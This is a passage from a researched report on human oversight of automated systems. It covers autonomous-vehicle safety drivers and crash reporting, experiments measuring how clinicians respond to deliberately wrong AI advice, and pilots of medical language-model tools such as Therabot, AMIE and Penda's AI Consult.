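A person can act as a fallback only if they have enough time to react and brake. For drivers at night, Exponent used typical reaction times of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Even an alarm at the start of the suppression would have sounded only 1.2 seconds before impact, leaving no time for the brakes to work after the operator reacted. Uber's design therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger before the software detected it.

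The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and could still have stopped short of the woman if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. According to Exponent's figures, an operator expecting pedestrians could have braked in time, but a surprised one might only have reduced the impact speed.

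Keeping operators attentive is harder than giving them enough time to react. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and research cited by the NTSB suggests that they get worse at it as the machine improves. This is called automation complacency, and it differs from automation bias in that the person misses the error because they are not looking. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A rule against phones does little to prevent complacency, so a pilot study should monitor operators' attention in real time and limit shift length. It could also measure how quickly operators respond to a staged hazard on a closed track after an hour or two without incident.

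Cruise also had human support, from a remote assistance centre in Arizona. Staff there connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started to pull over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. Waiting does little harm once a car has stopped, unlike when it is heading towards someone at 43 mph.

The remote staff also needed the right information and a duty to act on it. The first clip the car sent them lasted three seconds and covered only the collision. They could see and hear more over the live connection, but a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. A plan for a remote fallback should therefore state what the staff will see, what the car may do before they respond, and who calls an ambulance.

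### Rules for test drivers and crash reports

When the NTSB reported in 2019, Arizona still did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. At the time, developers could choose whether to submit safety assessments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require these assessments and evaluate them. In the European Union, Article 60a now requires qualified people to oversee tests of this kind.

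California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report within 10 days any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. It had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. That total includes collisions with minor damage and depends on how far the cars have driven, so it does not measure danger by itself.

A deadline also does not guarantee a complete report. Koopman notes that Cruise's one-day and 10-day reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging, which appeared only in the 30-day report. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to rely on a video to show what happened, that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But the law firm did not interview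 the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) points out. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Counts of injuries can be unreliable as well. Quinn Emanuel called this the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles driven by Cruise cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation after Cruise stopped operating, reports three collisions in Cruise's data that injured pedestrians, but doesn't give their dates. Regulators could rely less on a company's summary if they required the full video and sensor record of every injury crash, from before the first impact until the car's final stop.

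## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

The operator in Tempe could have braked at any time but did so only after the impact. Hospitals rely on a similar arrangement when they promise that a clinician will review everything an AI system produces. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, points out that this assumes people review effectively and consistently, which isn't always true. Giving people the right to override a system is little evidence of safety until someone measures whether they use it when the system is wrong.

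Researchers measure how wrong advice affects clinicians' decisions by supplying it on purpose, because in ordinary use nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. They choose cases with known answers, prepare advice that is right for some cases and wrong for others, and tell participants that it comes from an AI system. They then compare decisions made with wrong advice to decisions made with correct advice or none. Only the comparison with no advice shows whether clinicians would have done better alone.

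### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The review also describes one of the clearest medical experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious it looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a category. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

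| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The baseline is performance with correct advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping rather than wrong advice doing harm. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored somewhere in between.

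A wrong suggestion can also lead radiologists to miss a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancer.

Experience may give more protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a harmless feature as suspicious. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect experts.

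### A biased model, with and without explanations

In a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). For comparison, the clinicians judged two cases without AI before judging six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

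The researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, a heat map on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model.

| Advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Standard model | About 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | About 77% |
| Biased model | About 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | About 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while the standard one raised it by 2.9. If those figures held in practice, a model would have to behave like the standard one in about four cases out of five for clinicians to be as accurate with it as without it.

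The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant, Healthcare Dive reports. They should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A doctor may see a bright patch on a collarbone and not realise it is a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

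### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Physicians did better at rejecting wrong advice in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) sent 38 intensive care physicians one at a time into a room with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, which was a dangerous overdose or underdose for two of the six patients. The physicians could change their own doses, and said whether they would stop the AI from giving its dose automatically.

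The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes cases where physicians only asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% includes only stops. Counting only stops, about 13 of 76 dangerous doses would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague had intervened.

The researchers also measured how far the advice moved each physician's own dose:

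influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose).

Influence measures how far a physician moves from the planned dose towards the recommended one, from zero (ignoring the advice) to one (adopting it completely). A physician who plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 200 has an influence of 0.5. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. This is less reassuring than the 83%, because someone can refuse a dangerous dose and still move towards it. If the recommendation had been 1,000 ml, an influence of 0.1 would have raised the dose from 100 to 190.

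The errors were also easier to catch than many real ones would be. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses, which they acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. They also told the physicians that nobody had tested the system prospectively and put them under no time pressure.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic errors. In the records of 6,928 sepsis patients, the AI system's recommendations were better overall than the original treatment decisions, but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. These physicians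 clearly corrected a lot of bad advice, but this comparison doesn't show that they did better than they would have without it.

The mammography results may have been so much worse partly because the advice was harder to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is difficult to verify. An intensive care physician knows the usual range of doses and can immediately see when a recommendation is far outside it, but a radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category can only look again at the same faint shadow on the mammogram.

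The eye-tracking results fit this explanation. The intensive care physicians looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, whereas the radiologists looked less at cancers the AI had missed. A wrong "all clear" doesn't prompt a second look the way a strange dose does. A pilot that tests only obviously wrong recommendations will therefore overestimate how often clinicians override the AI's errors.

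### Flawed advice from a language model

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested written advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the others received the unmodified recommendations.

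Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those averages cover all six cases, although the flawed group received bad advice in only three. If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how these physicians would have done on their own.

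### Correct alerts that dispatchers did not act on

Clinicians can also fail by ignoring correct advice. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied this in a live randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Software analysed calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

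Among the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those with an alert and 90.5% of those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and recognition was no faster with the alert. In 22 of the 318 cases with an alert, the software correctly identified an arrest that the dispatcher never recognised.

The trial had little chance of finding a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so the difference could not have been that large even if dispatchers had followed every alert. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about seven points.

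In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) also suggest that the dispatchers' high recognition rate left little room for improvement. They further suggest that false alarms made dispatchers lose confidence in the software. Some of these researchers work for Corti, which sells such a system, but the false-alarm explanation is plausible because 82% of the alerts were false.

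Acting on a warning that is usually wrong can be sensible when missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unneeded ambulance. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that, across all the calls the software processed, acting on every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more cardiac arrests. It would also have required 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Many emergency services would accept that, unless the extra trips delayed help for other patients.

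### Measuring the quality of overrides

A pilot should report two rates:

- wrong advice rejected = wrong recommendations that people rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations
- right advice accepted = right recommendations that people followed ÷ all right recommendations

A clinician can reject all wrong advice by rejecting everything, or accept all right advice by accepting everything, so neither rate is enough on its own. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and accepted 71% of safe ones. But the best doses in sepsis are uncertain, so a physician who stopped a safe recommendation was not necessarily mistaken.

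Hospitals more often report overall agreement, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong advice | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Clinicians agree with the system 92.5% of the time. They accept 95% of its right advice but reject only 30% of its wrong advice. Over 1,000 cases, their overrides correct at most 30 errors and introduce 45, so at most 885 final decisions are right, compared with 900 without overrides.

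The two rates also need a baseline, because people may reach the same decision without the advice. The Danish dispatchers recognised 93% of the 318 arrests for which they saw a correct alert, missing 22. Going by the control group, they would have missed about 30 without the alerts. The alerts therefore account for only about eight of the recognised arrests, and that difference could be due to chance.

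A doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI may have made it independently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted automation bias only when a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This excludes other errors but still counts residents who would have chosen the same wrong answer without the AI. Recording each participant's decision before they see the advice identifies these cases.

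Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy often fail to show when AI support is useful to clinicians. They are right that a tool could score well on how often clinicians accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice, yet still be useless, for example if it were correct only on easy cases. For safety, though, a pilot most needs to measure how often clinicians reject wrong advice.

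### Evidence for the remedies

Explanations are the most studied remedy, and the results are poor. The heat-map experiment is one example. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) is another, and analysed where 19 of the intensive care physicians looked. The AI screen included four kinds of explanation. Physicians looked at these little more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not match how much they looked at them. Researchers who relied on a satisfaction survey in a pilot would have concluded that the explanations worked.

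In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's written reasoning did not undo the effect of a biased answer, although the estimate was extremely imprecise. Explanations also seem to add little to AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations.

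These findings cast some doubt on the FDA's fourth criterion, which keeps some software outside the device rules if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations, because professionals can review that basis and still miss an error. However, a heat map is a particularly vague basis, and a list of the laboratory results behind a recommendation might be easier to check.

**Showing uncertainty** has better support. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to the radiology society RSNA. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on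 a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but the test may have favoured the traffic light. Its colour came from the average rating of three other language models. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. A real error may come from a misleading case history or a common gap in training data, and the other models' ratings might then produce a green light. The next test should use errors that a model made on its own.

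Making advice less definite can also lead to worse decisions. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, physicians given less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those given simple recommendations.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** makes sense, and SickKids has built it into its planned kidney study, but the evidence for it is indirect. Every physician in the Imperial College simulation chose a dose first, and they still failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations. No group saw the advice immediately, so it is unknown whether choosing first lowered that figure. The step is still worth including in a pilot because it provides a baseline for measuring the advice's effect.

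A second reader might catch some of what the first misses. In the same simulation, adding requests for senior help raised the share of unsafe recommendations stopped or escalated from 83% to 92%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The higher figure assumes that the senior colleague would always reject the advice, but senior physicians in the study stopped only 83% themselves. Help also has to be available, and physicians asked for it in 40% of cases before they had seen the AI's advice. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones.

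A second person of lower rank may do little to stop an unsafe dose, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a nurse's objection will be enough. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

Training alone did not prevent the errors in the 2025 trial, where every participant had completed the 20-hour course. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving their dispatchers more education about the software, but they did not test whether more education would have improved compliance. Training has to discourage people from rejecting good advice as well as from following bad advice, because a lecture on AI's mistakes could make them reject more of both.

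### From simulations to daily work

These experiments show that clinicians can follow bad advice, but the percentages don't carry over directly to a hospital, partly because the advice was wrong so often. It was wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the first 10, a third of the intensive care cases and half of the written cases for the flawed-advice group. People who see that many errors may become suspicious, while a system that rarely fails can make people complacent, as in Uber's test cars. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often people miss an accurate system's errors. Most sepsis warnings are false, so the bigger danger with them may be that clinicians ignore the correct ones.

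*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan suspicious when a list contains more cancers than usual. Experiments often need such lists because a realistic sample of screening mammograms would contain hardly any cancers.

Written cases also leave out some of the ways a doctor might discover an error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed texts or structured tasks, whereas a doctor at work is still asking questions when advice arrives. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that even in the simulation suite, physicians could not observe a patient over several hours or discuss the case with a full team. Those opportunities would help a doctor who already had doubts, but a busy doctor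 with no doubts might never use them. Trials of live assistants, covered in the next section, come closer to real working conditions.

Errors that a system makes on its own are a useful check on those that researchers plant. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a model's responses, and doctors using the model usually identified such errors. Many of the errors were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. This is encouraging, but the count would leave out any errors the cardiologists overlooked.

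Before the live pilot, a hospital can test whether clinicians follow dangerous advice by running a simulation with its own staff, screens and typical workload, since it can't give such advice about real patients. If staff agree beforehand, it could also add stored scans with known answers and wrong AI marks to scan readers' normal worklist, and intercept the reports before they reach anyone's record. During the live pilot, it can log every first decision, recommendation and final decision, and have independent experts review a random sample, including cases where the clinician and the system agreed.

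The more wrong recommendations a study includes, the more precisely it can measure how often staff reject them. If staff reject 24 out of 30, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%, and it would be wider if a few people made most of the decisions. A live pilot of a system that errs 5% of the time would need about 600 recommendations to produce 30 errors, whereas a simulation could show two errors to each of 15 clinicians in an afternoon.

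## Language models in live care: therapy, diagnosis and clinic visits

Researchers running a simulation know which advice is wrong because they wrote it, but when a language model writes to a real patient or clinician, someone has to read and judge the text, sometimes after the recipient has acted on it. Staff in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot monitored its messages after it sent them. At a Boston clinic, a doctor watched patients' conversations with Google's diagnostic chatbot as they happened. At clinics in Nairobi, a language model checked clinicians' notes and never wrote to patients.

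### Why text is harder to guard than a score

A sepsis model produces one number, so a hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold. Hospitals cannot control a chatbot's errors this way, because a single reply can contain the right diagnosis, an invented test result and advice to wait when the patient should go to hospital. A reply can also be dangerous because it leaves out a warning, even if every sentence in it is true.

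A study of Google's diagnostic chatbot gives no support to making a model abstain when it is unsure, though the test was weak. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) examined the chatbot's confidence in its diagnoses after each turn of a conversation. Confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not the chatbot was heading for the right answer, and higher confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. Only about ten of the final lists of diagnoses were wrong, which limits what the study can show about confidence and error.

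Doctors also disagree about what counts as an error. In the Nairobi study, two physicians independently rated the records of 1,387 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Their agreement on whether a record contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An error rate for medical text therefore depends heavily on who does the rating.

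Harm may also build up over a conversation. Suppose someone anxious about headaches asks a chatbot about them every night. Each reply is sympathetic and medically reasonable, but after a month the person is checking for symptoms all day and has stopped sleeping. A filter that judges each message separately would pass all of them. The doctors who supervised Google's chatbot raised a similar risk, that it might validate health anxiety too much, though they had not seen it happen.

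Errors that are rare per message can still affect many conversations. If 0.5% of replies contained a serious error, and errors were independent of each other, about 18% of conversations with 40 replies would contain at least one. A pilot should therefore report errors per conversation and per participant as well as per message.

### Therabot: monitoring messages after they are sent

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot on expert-written dialogues that simulated cognitive behavioural therapy, according to Psychiatric News (2025). Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, giving 106 access and putting the other 104 on a waiting list.

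The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* says that researchers recruited participants nationwide through ads on Meta's platforms. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed with mental health disorders, whereas Psychiatric News says they reported their own symptoms. The difference matters for safety because staff who know a participant only through a questionnaire and a chat have little information to act on in a crisis.

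Nobody approved Therabot's messages before participants read them. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff monitored all of its responses and contacted participants if a response was inappropriate or there was an immediate safety concern. Monitoring messages after they are sent can repair harm but not prevent it. For example, if the chatbot gives bad advice about medication at 11 p.m. and a staff member reads it at 9 a.m., the participant has had ten hours to follow it.

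A pilot that uses this arrangement should report the longest delay before a person read a message, as well as the typical one. It should also count calls made to correct the chatbot's replies separately from calls made because of what a participant wrote. The first count shows how often the chatbot goes wrong. Someone who writes about suicide may need a call even if the chatbot replied well, so the second count mainly reflects how ill the participants are.

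### Detecting a crisis

Software can alert staff to the most urgent messages. In the pilot in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and used preset criteria to decide that none of these participants needed a call.

This shows that the staff could keep up with the alerts, but not that the software would catch a real crisis. A keyword alert may flag "this headache is killing me" and miss "I'm giving my dog to my sister this weekend". Staff can count the misses only by reading the conversations that did not trigger an alert, which is a good reason to monitor every conversation during a pilot, even if that would be impractical later.

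Two hours is also a long time for someone in immediate danger, so the chatbot should show emergency contacts as soon as it detects a possible crisis, while the alert goes to a named person on duty. If nobody is on duty at night, participants need to know that before they start.

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* warns that people in a crisis may turn to a chatbot instead of a professional, and may assume it has clinical authority. Participants in the Therabot trial reported trusting the chatbot about as much as people trust a mental health professional. Trust probably helps the therapy, but it also makes people more likely to confide a crisis to the chatbot and to follow a bad reply.

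### The limits of a waiting-list comparison

Dartmouth reports that symptoms improved significantly in the Therabot group. But that group had a new app and daily prompts to use it, while the people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet. Some of the benefit may have come from having something to do every day and expecting it to help.

The monitoring also makes the trial's results harder to interpret. A call from staff after a frightening message is itself a form of care, and the waiting-list group had no chatbot conversations to prompt one. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the staff monitoring it, and a company that released the chatbot without them could not assume the same results for symptoms or safety.

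*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a better comparison. One group used a chatbot trained to give a short, goal-focused therapy, another used an ordinary chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o, and a third only filled in the assessments. The second group helps separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of chatting to a machine. However, the participants were not patients or looking for treatment, so the study provides little evidence about crises.

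### AMIE: a doctor watching the conversation

Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston took part in a study of Google's chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). Each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. The study excluded people who needed emergency care, were known to be pregnant or had booked their appointment for a mental health problem. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

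A doctor watched each conversation through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The doctor's camera and microphone were off, but the patient knew someone was there. The doctor had instructions to interrupt if any of these conditions arose:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement
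- a request from the patient to stop

Immediately after the conversation, the supervising doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. A dangerous message could still reach the patient, but a doctor could respond within seconds and correct it before the patient left the call.

The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. They had scheduled this pause in advance, so nobody had to argue that something had gone wrong to justify it. The review led to no changes in the protocol.

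None of the 100 conversations met a condition for stopping, though this result is compatible with a true rate of about 3% (see the next section). The supervising doctor spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to ask a question to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had said that a past operation was still to come.

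AMIE had become slow after 50 of the 100 conversations, so the researchers switched its model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but the safety record of each version covers only about 50 conversations. A silent trial would normally keep the model fixed for this reason.

The study also could not show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needed to be sent to emergency care, because none did. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online because they knew they were being watched. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe.

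Screening failed to exclude two of the 114 people who began the study. During the chat, both turned out to have a concern about pregnancy or mental health that did not match the reason recorded for their appointment. At the same rate, the 1,452 urgent visits booked at the clinic during the study would have included about 25 such cases. A chatbot in ordinary use therefore needs a way to hand over patients who should have been screened out.

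### What the Boston doctors received

The doctor at the appointment was always a different one from the doctor who had watched the chat, and received the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers sensibly withheld from doctors and patients and used only for evaluation. Physicians who rated the plans without knowing who had written them found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's and the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value.

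AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases. The first item was correct in only 55, so many patients arrived having read a leading suggestion that was wrong. A doctor who has seen the list can deal with this in a minute or two. But in 16 of the 60 completed surveys, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or the summary. The software was separate from the clinic's records, and research staff had to email the documents. If a pilot counts the treating doctor as a safeguard, it should check before each appointment that the doctor has received and opened the transcript or summary.

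In 57% of the other 44 surveys, doctors said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. They rated it somewhat harmful in one case. The survey does not show whether the changes were improvements.

### AI Consult: a model that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. These officers treat problems ranging from colds to chest pain. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes.

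When a clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The answer comes back in under three seconds on average:

- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

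The clinician can keep their decision even after a red alert. Wrong advice can therefore harm a patient only if the clinician follows it, so the main danger is automation bias.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

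Penda had to set the boundaries between the colours by giving the model written definitions and examples. Testing revealed problems that a test of the model's medical knowledge would not have. Early on, the tool gave too many red alerts for incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed that rule but still treated missing vital signs as a reason for a red alert. The display also had faults. Acknowledging one alert could make the model check a half-written note and produce another. Before the green tick was added, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

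### Errors with and without AI Consult

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently. The final comparison involved 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups they describe add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

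The researchers randomly sampled 5,666 visits from the whole period, and 108 physicians rated the records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The main results cover the visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
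|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The improvement is substantial for such a light intervention, but about half of the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error. The green tick is also a weak assurance. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where its last check of the diagnosis was green. The tool missed these errors, and a tired clinician who sees a green tick may stop looking for them.

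The physicians judged only the written records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters at the end of the study compared with 490 for those without it. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the patient received the same care, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Visits also took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

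### Getting clinicians to respond

In the first month, clinicians received training on the tool but little further encouragement to use it. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Some clinicians in that group ignored them, and some probably never saw them, because the software was slow and the red alerts did not always appear.

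Penda fixed the software and then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, managers discussed cases in which an alert had helped, and each clinician received their own figures and their rank among peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Because the software fixes and the coaching came close together, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

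Clinicians ranked by visits left in red can improve their position by following every red alert, including the wrong ones, or by rewording the note until the alert goes away. Penda's figures would not reveal either behavior. A hospital that copies the method should also review a sample of red alerts and give credit for rejecting bad advice.

### Deaths and other safety reports

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three of the seven, the tool had given a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In another three, it had failed to suggest anything safer, and in one of these a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. In the seventh, the notes lacked the information the tool would have needed.

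Twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits is a low number, but the reporting system depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. If a patient took an unnecessary drug on the tool's advice and recovered anyway, probably no one would report it. The absence of reported harm from the tool's advice is therefore only modest evidence that the advice caused none.

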